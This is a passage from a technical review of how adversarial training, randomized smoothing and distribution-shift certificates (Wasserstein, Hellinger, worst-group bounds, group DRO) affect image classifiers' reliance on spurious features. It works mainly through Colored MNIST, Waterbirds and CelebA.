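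A stronger cue raised accuracy, especially under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times as large under attack. This is because the cue is far too large for an ordinary attack to undo. Raising 1,024 pixel values by 0.25 is a change of norm 8 (slightly less where values hit the maximum). Even when an attack hides the object, the color still rules out half of the classes. Using brightness as the added cue gave a similar result, as did natural backgrounds, where the gain was larger under attack for nearly every network.

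This contradicts the claim that spurious features in general make a network easy to attack. It also shows that a network can score well on robustness by relying on a large spurious cue, as long as the correlation holds. The color rule on Colored MNIST has near-maximal certified radii for the same reason. The result does not show that adversarial training increases reliance on color, since the networks tested were not trained on attacks.

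### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for exceptions to this tradeoff in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Each example in their setup has a label y, which is either 1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centered on yμ₁. The spurious feature is centered on yμ₂ for a share ζ of the examples and on −yμ₂ for the rest. They measure how easy it is to classify by a feature, which they call its *separability*, as the squared distance of its centers from zero relative to its spread. This equals μ² if the spread is 1.

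Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attacks change whenever the network does. Wang and colleagues replaced it with two stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Move every training example by ε in the direction that most weakens this classifier's correct answer, and train a second classifier on the moved data.

They then compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could make the second classifier worse. ℓ∞ perturbations improved it over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and still improved it under a strong correlation if the core feature was more separable. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve it.

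A simpler classifier shows why. Suppose that it weights each feature by the feature's average value for label 1, divided by the variance within a label. The core feature's average is μ₁. The spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because the contradicting examples cancel part of it. An ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both averages by the same ε, so the smaller one loses a larger share of its value. For ε = 0.5:

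| μ₁ | μ₂ | ζ | Core average | Spurious average | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 2.0 → 1.5 (−25%) | 0.8 → 0.3 (−63%) | falls |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 2.0 → 1.5 (−25%) | 1.8 → 1.3 (−28%) | falls slightly |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.0 → 1.5 (−25%) | 2.7 → 2.2 (−19%) | rises |
| 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 3.0 → 2.5 (−17%) | 1.8 → 1.3 (−28%) | falls |

Reliance on the spurious feature falls whenever (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is less than μ₁. An ℓ2 perturbation instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The contradicting examples increase the spurious feature's variance, so its weight is low relative to its average value. The perturbation therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's average value than of the core feature's, and reliance on the spurious feature rises.

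The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the regression example, the ℓ∞ condition also compares how strongly each feature varies with the label, so under both models an ℓ∞ attack favors whichever feature varies more. However, the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues puts no weight on spurious features without an attack, so an attack cannot reduce that weight. The classifier of Wang and colleagues, like real networks, uses the spurious feature from the start, because its core feature is imperfect. This initial reliance could be why ℓ∞ training reduced background reliance in some of the ImageNet networks, which Moayeri and colleagues could not explain with their theory.

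All these experiments use linear classifiers and artificial data. Wang and colleagues repeated them with attacks recomputed at every training step, and the pattern held. But they point out that nobody has a good way to measure the separability of a feature such as a forest background in photographs, so the condition can't yet predict what adversarial training will do to a real network.

### One attack for a whole domain

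Some researchers hope that adversarial training will make networks learn core features, because a feature that stays predictive under attack, such as an object's shape, may also stay predictive in a new domain. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. It uses artificial data in which several features predict the label, some simpler than others. Networks trained against small attacks used only the simplest features. Scrambling those features reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling the more complex ones had no effect. Training against larger attacks failed, producing classifiers with 50% accuracy.

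Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed domain-wise adversarial training (DAT) in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. DAT searches for a single perturbation per training domain and adds it to every image from that domain. They expected this perturbation to capture what the images of a domain have in common, such as grass behind every animal, and so teach the network to ignore those shared features. They also showed that, for small perturbations, DAT's penalty resembles IRMv1's but weights the images differently.

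On Colored MNIST, the accuracies were as follows. The first three columns name the test domain by how often color matches the label there.

| Method | 90% | 80% | 10% (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, settings chosen on training domains | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| DAT, settings chosen on training domains | 72.4% | 73.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| ERM, settings chosen on test images | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
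| DAT, settings chosen on test images | 78.5% | 79.3% | 47.5% | 68.4% |

Xin and colleagues emphasize the 68.4%, which is close to the 70.2% they list for IRM. But without test images to choose the settings, DAT does no better than the color rule on the reversed domain. Even with test images, its accuracy there is 47.5%, below the constant classifier's 50%. About two fifths of DAT's gain in the last row comes from the other two test domains, where its accuracy exceeds the 75% that a perfect shape rule can reach. Those networks must have used color, and selection on test images favored the ones that used it in the right direction.

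The different weighting of images may explain the failure. Under the simple color rule, a perturbation that makes every image slightly greener pushes label-1 images toward a wrong answer and label-0 images toward a right one. If the labels are equally common and the digits equally bright, the two effects cancel, and DAT's penalty for small perturbations is zero. IRMv1's penalty for this rule is not zero, because it measures whether the scores are too confident in a domain, and the two labels' contributions to that measure do not cancel.

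When Xin and colleagues chose the settings on test images, ordinary adversarial training, with a separate attack for each image, averaged 57.9% on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5% for ERM. On NICO, a set of photographs with misleading contexts, it scored 70.5% and ERM scored 72.1%. These differences are small, and they are weak evidence of how much harm strong attacks do. The search for settings on Colored MNIST included attack budgets as low as 0.1, so the chosen network may have trained almost normally.

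### Certified against changes that alter the digit

A network can also become insensitive to the core feature. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* shows this by altering MNIST digits in ways that people notice but that don't change a robust network's prediction. An algorithm finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changes the original toward it within a fixed limit on the size of the change. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty volunteers labeled a mix of altered and normal digits.

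One of the tested networks had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered by the algorithm within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the volunteers only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof is correct that the network's answers stay the same, but some of the alterations changed which digit the volunteers saw.

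Networks trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, although the digits had been altered by much more than that.

According to the paper, such a network can score well on normal test images because datasets contain *overly robust features*, which predict the label even under perturbations large enough to change what the image shows. One example is the number of bright pixels. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well within MNIST, even when every pixel is changed by 0.4.

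In a small example, the data has two features. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in 95% of the dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. A network trained against this attacker can therefore be right 95% of the time by using only the second feature, while the first gives it no reliable information. This is the case of a large-scale spurious feature under an ℓ∞ attack, except that the attack here also changes the true class.

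Color in Colored MNIST is also overly robust. Recoloring a typical digit is a change of norm 13, whereas the same paper's algorithm for turning one digit into another with as few pixel changes as possible changed only 26 pixels on average, a norm of at most about 5.

Smoothing certificates on MNIST are too small for this problem to arise often. At σ = 0.25, no certified radius exceeds 0.953, and changes that small can turn few digits into other digits. By comparison, changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 11.2, which is larger than the norm of a typical digit. The training might still make a network less sensitive to shape beyond the certified radius.

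More informative training data can restore some of that response. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested networks on 100 digits that people had altered by hand. Ordinary adversarial training lowered agreement with human labels from 80.0% to 57.9%. Adding 500 altered digits labeled by volunteers and training on both kinds of image at once raised agreement to 71.0%, but accuracy under ordinary attacks fell from 88.9% to 79.0%. Like pairs of recolored digits, the extra images provide information about which changes matter.

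### Training on noise instead of attacks

Of the four smoothing methods tested on reversed colors, only SmoothAdv attacks images during training. Those attacks are bounded in ℓ2 norm, and training against such attacks increased background reliance most consistently in the ImageNet networks. But SmoothAdv had the highest accuracy of the four on reversed colors, so the ImageNet result does not simply extend to this test. The linear theory does not cover color, and a network that already follows color on most images can hardly become much more dependent on it.

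The other methods train on Gaussian noise, and the linear model makes a prediction for that as well. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every feature changes the expected squared error of a linear predictor to

σ_θ² + σ²·‖θ‖₂².

This is the loss under an ℓ2 attack with ε = σ, minus the middle term. Training with noise therefore also favors small weights, and spreading weight onto a correlated spurious feature keeps them small. In the earlier two-feature example, training with σ = 0.5 gives optimal weights of 0.66 on the core feature and 0.22 on the spurious one. Training against an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 gives about 0.79 and 0.15, so noise of this size shifts even more weight to the spurious feature than the attack does. If the correlation then reverses, the noise-trained predictor's ordinary squared error rises from 0.054 to 0.289.

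Experiments on photographs suggest that the effect depends on the kind of spurious feature, and that training with noise helps if that feature is texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used images with conflicting cues, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant's skin. When an ordinary ResNet-50 recognized either the shape or the texture, it classified the image by shape 19.5% of the time. Training with Gaussian noise on half of the images raised this to 30.7%, the largest increase from any of the six alterations tested individually. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one percentage point.

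The results on foggy images suggested that noise training shifts a network's reliance from fine detail, such as texture, to broad, low-frequency content. Yin and colleagues found the same shift in networks trained on noise and in networks trained on attacks. When they perturbed only the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of these. The color of a whole digit, or a stretch of water behind a bird, is mostly low-frequency content, so noise training should increase reliance on such cues even though it reduces reliance on texture. However, frequency alone is an imperfect guide. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, and it did worse on real fog than an ordinary network, with 46% accuracy compared with 74% at the highest severity.

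Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training with Gaussian noise increases reliance on the background in Waterbirds or on color in Colored MNIST. The closest evidence is that networks trained with Gaussian noise were less accurate on reversed colors at σ = 0.25 than at σ = 0.12. That experiment didn't include a network of the same design trained without noise. Certification also adds noise to the test images, which hides shape regardless of what the network has learned. Testing such networks on clean images would separate the effect of training from the effect of noise at test time.

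In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) add different amounts of noise to different features during training. They encode each image as a short list of numbers, trained so that each number captures a separate aspect of the image. They then add more noise to the numbers that correlate more strongly with the label, which they take to be the likely spurious features. For small noise, they show that this amounts to penalizing the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to its squared correlation with the label. GLEAN instead adds equal noise to its encodings, which penalizes sensitivity to core and spurious features alike.

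The method depends on spurious features being the better predictors in training. This holds on Colored MNIST, where the correlation with the label across the pooled training domains is 0.7 for color and 0.5 for shape. If the encoding had one number for each, the penalty on color would be about twice as heavy. In the simplified Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, which gives correlations of 1 and 0.9, so such an encoding would put the heavier penalty on the bird.

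## Guarantees against the change in correlation itself

Some methods prove a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy for every test distribution in a given set. Such a proof can cover a change in how often color matches the label across a test set, which a certificate for a single image cannot. Colored MNIST is a good test for these proofs because its distributions are known exactly. In the examples below, the two labels are equally common, and the share of images whose color matches the label falls from 90%, as in the second training domain, to 10%.

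### Limiting the average change

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) measures a shift by its *Wasserstein distance* ε. For two sets of labeled images, ε is the smallest average change per image that turns one set into the other while keeping the labels fixed. If a fifth of the images need a change of norm 0.5 and the rest need none, ε is 0.1.

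The classifier in this method adds Gaussian noise to the image once and returns the base classifier's answer, without a vote. Its accuracy on the two distributions differs by at most

ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2·σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

At σ = 0.25, an average change of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, however unevenly an attacker spreads the changes over the images. The proof has three steps:

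1. The noisy copies of two images at distance d form two overlapping clouds. The chance of a right answer can differ between the images by at most the share of one cloud that lies outside the overlap, which is ψ(d).
2. Pair every original image with its altered version under the cheapest plan. The two accuracies then differ by at most the average of ψ(d) over all pairs.
3. ψ rises more and more slowly as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) cannot exceed ψ of the average distance, which is ψ(ε).

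In the color reversal, digits have a norm of roughly 5 after the images are shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. A red and a green digit with a norm of 5 are √2 × 5, or about 7.07, apart, whatever their shapes. The reversal changes the color of 80% of the images, so ε is 0.8 × 7.07, or about 5.7. At σ = 0.25, ψ(5.7) is 1 to more than 20 decimal places. Under the bound, accuracy could therefore fall by 100 points, so the bound is uninformative.

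Only part of this is due to a loose proof. After step 2, the limit is 80 points, because 80% of the pairs are far apart and the rest have not moved. Step 3 raises it to 100. But no proof that covers every base classifier can prove a limit below 80 points while color remains visible through the noise, because the color rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. With σ = 4.2, the bound would limit the loss to 50 points, but the norm of the noise would be about 17 times that of the digit.

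### Random colors instead of pixel noise

The same theorem works for other kinds of noise and other measures of distance. Kumar and colleagues define a color shift by three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. The shift multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its number, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The size of the shift is the norm of the three numbers, so doubling the red channel is a shift of size 1, even though it may change the pixels a lot.

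If the classifier adds Gaussian noise to these three numbers instead of to the pixels, ψ has the same form as before. With σ = 10, an average color shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 points. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, a later version of the paper by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, reports that the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network on shifted images.

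A different kind of randomness removes the dependence on ε. The classifier picks one of the three channels at random, scales it to full brightness and sets the other two to zero. A color shift only multiplies channels, so the original image and its shifted version produce the same three possible inputs with the same probabilities. ψ is then zero, and a color shift of any size leaves accuracy unchanged. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way.

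This guarantee does not cover Colored MNIST, because multiplying an empty channel leaves it empty. No color shift turns a purely red digit green, so the distance between the two is infinite. Choosing a channel at random would also produce a blank image whenever the channel was empty, and the position of the remaining channel would still reveal the color. Photographs rarely have an empty channel, so the problem hardly matters on CIFAR-10.

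Randomizing hue does protect against a reversal of the correlation between color and label. Kumar and colleagues also tested a classifier that rotates all the hues in an image by a random angle, drawn evenly from the full circle. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% for hue rotations of any size. A rotation of 120 degrees turns pure red into pure green, so after a random rotation, the red and green copies of a digit are equally likely to have any given hue. Images with the same label also have the same mix of digits in every domain. A classifier of this kind therefore has the same accuracy on Colored MNIST whether color agrees with the label 90% or 10% of the time, apart from sampling error.

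As with pairs of recolored digits, randomizing color requires knowing that color is the spurious feature. It also removes useful information if color is a core feature, as it is for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Other spurious features are harder to randomize, because the proof needs a family of transformations whose parameters add when the transformations are applied in sequence, as rotation angles do. Nobody has such a family for turning a lake behind a bird into a forest. Kumar and colleagues say their fixed distances may not describe changes in weather or facial expression well.

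### A bound for any model

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no noise and no knowledge of the spurious feature. They measure the shift by its *Hellinger distance* H, which compares how often each labeled image occurs in the two distributions. If p and q are these frequencies,

H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)² = 1 − Σ √(p·q).

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no images. For Colored MNIST, we only need the frequencies of the four combinations of label and color, because the digits within each combination are the same in every domain. Before the reversal, the two matching combinations have a frequency of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each. The reversal swaps these values. For each combination, the square root of the product of its frequencies before and after the reversal is √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15,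 so H² = 1 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.4.

The method treats the classifier as a black box. It requires only that the loss have a known maximum and that the shift not be too large. For error rates, the formula of Weber and colleagues can be written with two angles:

error after the shift ≤ sin²(a + b), where sin²a is the error before the shift and cos b = 1 − H².

The bound applies as long as a + b is at most 90 degrees. It treats the square roots of each distribution's frequencies as a vector of length 1, and b is the angle between the two vectors. For H² = 0.4, b is 53.1 degrees. The color rule is wrong on 10% of the original images, so a is 18.4 degrees. The bound on its error is then sin²(71.6°), or 90%, which guarantees an accuracy of 10%.

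| Classifier | Accuracy at 90% agreement | Guaranteed accuracy after the reversal | Actual accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color rule | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect shape rule, 25% label noise | 75% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Perfect shape rule, no label noise | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Always label 1 | 50% | none | 50% |

The bound is exact for the color rule but almost worthless for the shape rule. It ranks the color rule higher because it uses only the error rate and the size of the shift, so it has to allow for whichever shift of that size makes the classifier's errors most common. For the color rule, this is the color reversal. For the shape rule, it is a shift in which nearly every label contradicts the digit, which has nothing to do with color but is no larger than the color reversal in Hellinger distance.

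A shape rule with 25% label noise is guaranteed at least 50% accuracy only while H² is below about 0.034. H² reaches that value when agreement between color and label falls from 90% to about 70%.

Weber and colleagues also tested a network on a version of Colored MNIST without label noise. In training, color always matched the label, and the network classified the training images perfectly. They then mixed in a growing share of images with reversed colors, on which the network failed, and found that the certificate was close to the measured error. If a share γ of the mixture comes from the training distribution, H² is 1 − √γ, and the angle formula gives a bound of 1 − γ for a network with no training errors. The certificate was close because this is exactly the error of a network that is wrong on every reversed image. A network that recognized shapes would have got the same certificate but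 made no errors.

Weber and colleagues obtained informative bounds, with 99% confidence, for full-sized networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Earlier certificates required smooth models, and the largest dataset in their comparison of such methods was MNIST. But using the bound requires knowing how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from data as largely an open problem.

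The Hellinger distance suits correlation shift better than diversity shift. If every test bird has snow behind it and no training bird does, the two distributions share no images, so the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee. The Wasserstein distance stays finite if each label is as common in the test data as in the training data, but it is useful only if adding snow counts as a small change.

### Changing only the mix of groups

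The bound for the shape rule is so poor because it allows for changes that a color reversal does not involve. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, rule these out by dividing the data into groups by label and a sensitive attribute, such as sex. In one version of their method, only the sizes of the groups may change, while the distribution of examples within each group stays fixed. They measure the loss in each group, then calculate the highest average loss for any permitted mix of groups within a chosen Hellinger distance.

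Kang and colleagues permit only mixes in which the attribute does not predict the label, because they want to certify performance in a fair setting. With color as the attribute, the nearest such mix has 50% agreement and an H² of 0.106. At this distance, their method gives a maximum error of 50% for the color rule and 25% for the shape rule, and both are the true values. The bound of Weber and colleagues would give 50% and 70%. On six datasets about people, including income and law school data, Kang and colleagues compared their bound with the loss on 30,000 random mixes and found that the bound was usually tight.

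The reversed colors fall outside their set, because color still predicts the label there, only in the opposite direction. A simpler bound covers them. Certified accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' values c_g(r), and a weighted average is never below its smallest term, so

certified accuracy at r ≥ the lowest c_g(r).

If we know the groups and each one has the same distribution in every domain, the lowest certified accuracy among the groups is a lower bound on accuracy for every mix of them. This bound doesn't require an estimate of the distance between domains, and it holds even if an attacker also alters every image in the new mix by less than r. Unlike GLEAN's cross-domain theorem, it limits how far accuracy can fall.

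Suppose that a smoothed classifier has the following results on 10,000 held-out images from the two training domains:

| Group | Images | Right, with a certified radius of at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 4,250 | 70% |
| Label 0, green | 4,250 | 68% |
| Label 1, green | 750 | 52% |
| Label 0, red | 750 | 48% |

Its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 66% on this mix and would be 52% on the reversed colors. No mix can bring it below 48%. By the same measure, the color rule and the constant classifier both get 0%, and a perfect shape rule gets 75%.

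The 48% is an estimate from 750 images. To be 99.9% confident about all four groups at once, we can compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each group, allowing each a quarter of the 0.1% error probability. The lowest of these bounds is 41.6%. We subtract another 0.1 percentage points to allow for images on which CERTIFY returned too large a radius by chance. Kang and colleagues include sampling error in their certificates in a similar way.

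### Where the worst-group guarantee fails

Small groups weaken the guarantee. If the lowest group had only 56 images, as many as the smallest training group in Waterbirds, and 27 of them counted as correct, the observed share would still be 48%, but the lower bound would be only about 26%.

A more basic problem is that the relevant groups may be unknown. If the network relies on the thickness of the pen strokes, it may score well on every group defined by color, yet a change in how thickness correlates with the label could still sharply reduce its accuracy. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) does not need fixed groups. It certifies performance over subpopulations defined by any variable or combination of attributes the user chooses. The result may be too conservative, according to the paper, and the user still has to choose a variable that captures the problem,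 such as stroke thickness in this example.

Certification needs group labels only for the held-out images, which are often easier to label than a whole training set. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains without group labels but uses them to choose a model and for the final evaluation. One could compute a worst-group guarantee for a network trained that way.

The guarantee is also invalid if the images within a group change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae changed the smallest group in three datasets. In Colored MNIST, they rotated that group's digits by 90 degrees at test time. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. In CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses at test. On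 CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a network trained for its worst group fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. A guarantee based on the original images would have been wrong by nearly 30 points, although the group definitions had not changed.

### Training for the worst group

The network in that test used *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large neural networks. Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the highest average loss in any group:

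minimize max_g (average loss in group g) over the network's weights.

Minimizing the loss on the worst group is the same as minimizing it on the worst possible mix of groups, because that mix consists entirely of the worst group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it picks a group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's current loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network using the group's loss scaled by the group's weight.

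On its own, this often fails. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that it works much better if something prevents a perfect fit, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping the training early. Accuracies on the worst group of test images were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
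|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the fit is nearly perfect | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions make ERM worse. If the network can't fit every example, ERM fits the small groups worst because they hardly affect the average loss. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point in the largest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a low training loss in the small groups does not guarantee high test accuracy there. A worst-group guarantee therefore has to come from held-out images, even for a network trained with group DRO.

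On Colored MNIST, Jo and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM. The group DRO result is close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would achieve. But group DRO uses information that IRM lacks, because its group labels include the color of every training image.

Jo and colleagues extended group DRO to shifts within groups. For each training image, their method moves the network's internal features a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, and then trains on the moved features. The permitted distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of images in the group, because a small sample is less likely to represent its group well. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

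| Test images | Group DRO | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colored MNIST, smallest group rotated | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, labels corrected | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, seabirds in the smallest group | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, glasses in the smallest group | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The 12-point gain on CelebA is far larger than the variation between runs, but the 6-point gain on rotated digits is smaller than the 8-point standard deviation of group DRO's result there. Even with the extension, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 18 points when the glasses appeared.

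*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for uncertainty within groups. On the Adult income dataset, its method kept worst-group accuracy above 60% across a wide range of shifts. Methods that guard against shifts without using groups sometimes did worse than ERM, with worst-group accuracy close to zero.

None of these training methods comes with a proof about the finished network's accuracy under a shift. Jo and colleagues prove that their training objective is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the limit applies to the exact worst case, which they approximate with a single step for each image. They also measure changes in the network's features, not in pixels.

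Smoothing could supply the missing proof. Jo and colleagues train against test sets that can mix the groups in any proportion and move each image's features by up to a fixed distance. If we measure this distance in pixels and use the same limit r for every group, the lowest certified accuracy of any group at r is a lower bound on accuracy for any such test set. GLEAN's certificate for noisy encodings could provide the same guarantee for distances between features.

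Nobody appears to have published a method that combines group DRO with randomized smoothing. The penalty of Jin and colleagues is similar, but it protects the worst class, not the worst group. A first experiment could train a base classifier with group DRO on noisy images from the two training domains of Colored MNIST and report certified accuracy for each group. The noise might help prevent the perfect fit that makes group DRO ineffective. But it also hides shape before color, so the worst group's certified accuracy could still fall quickly as σ increases.
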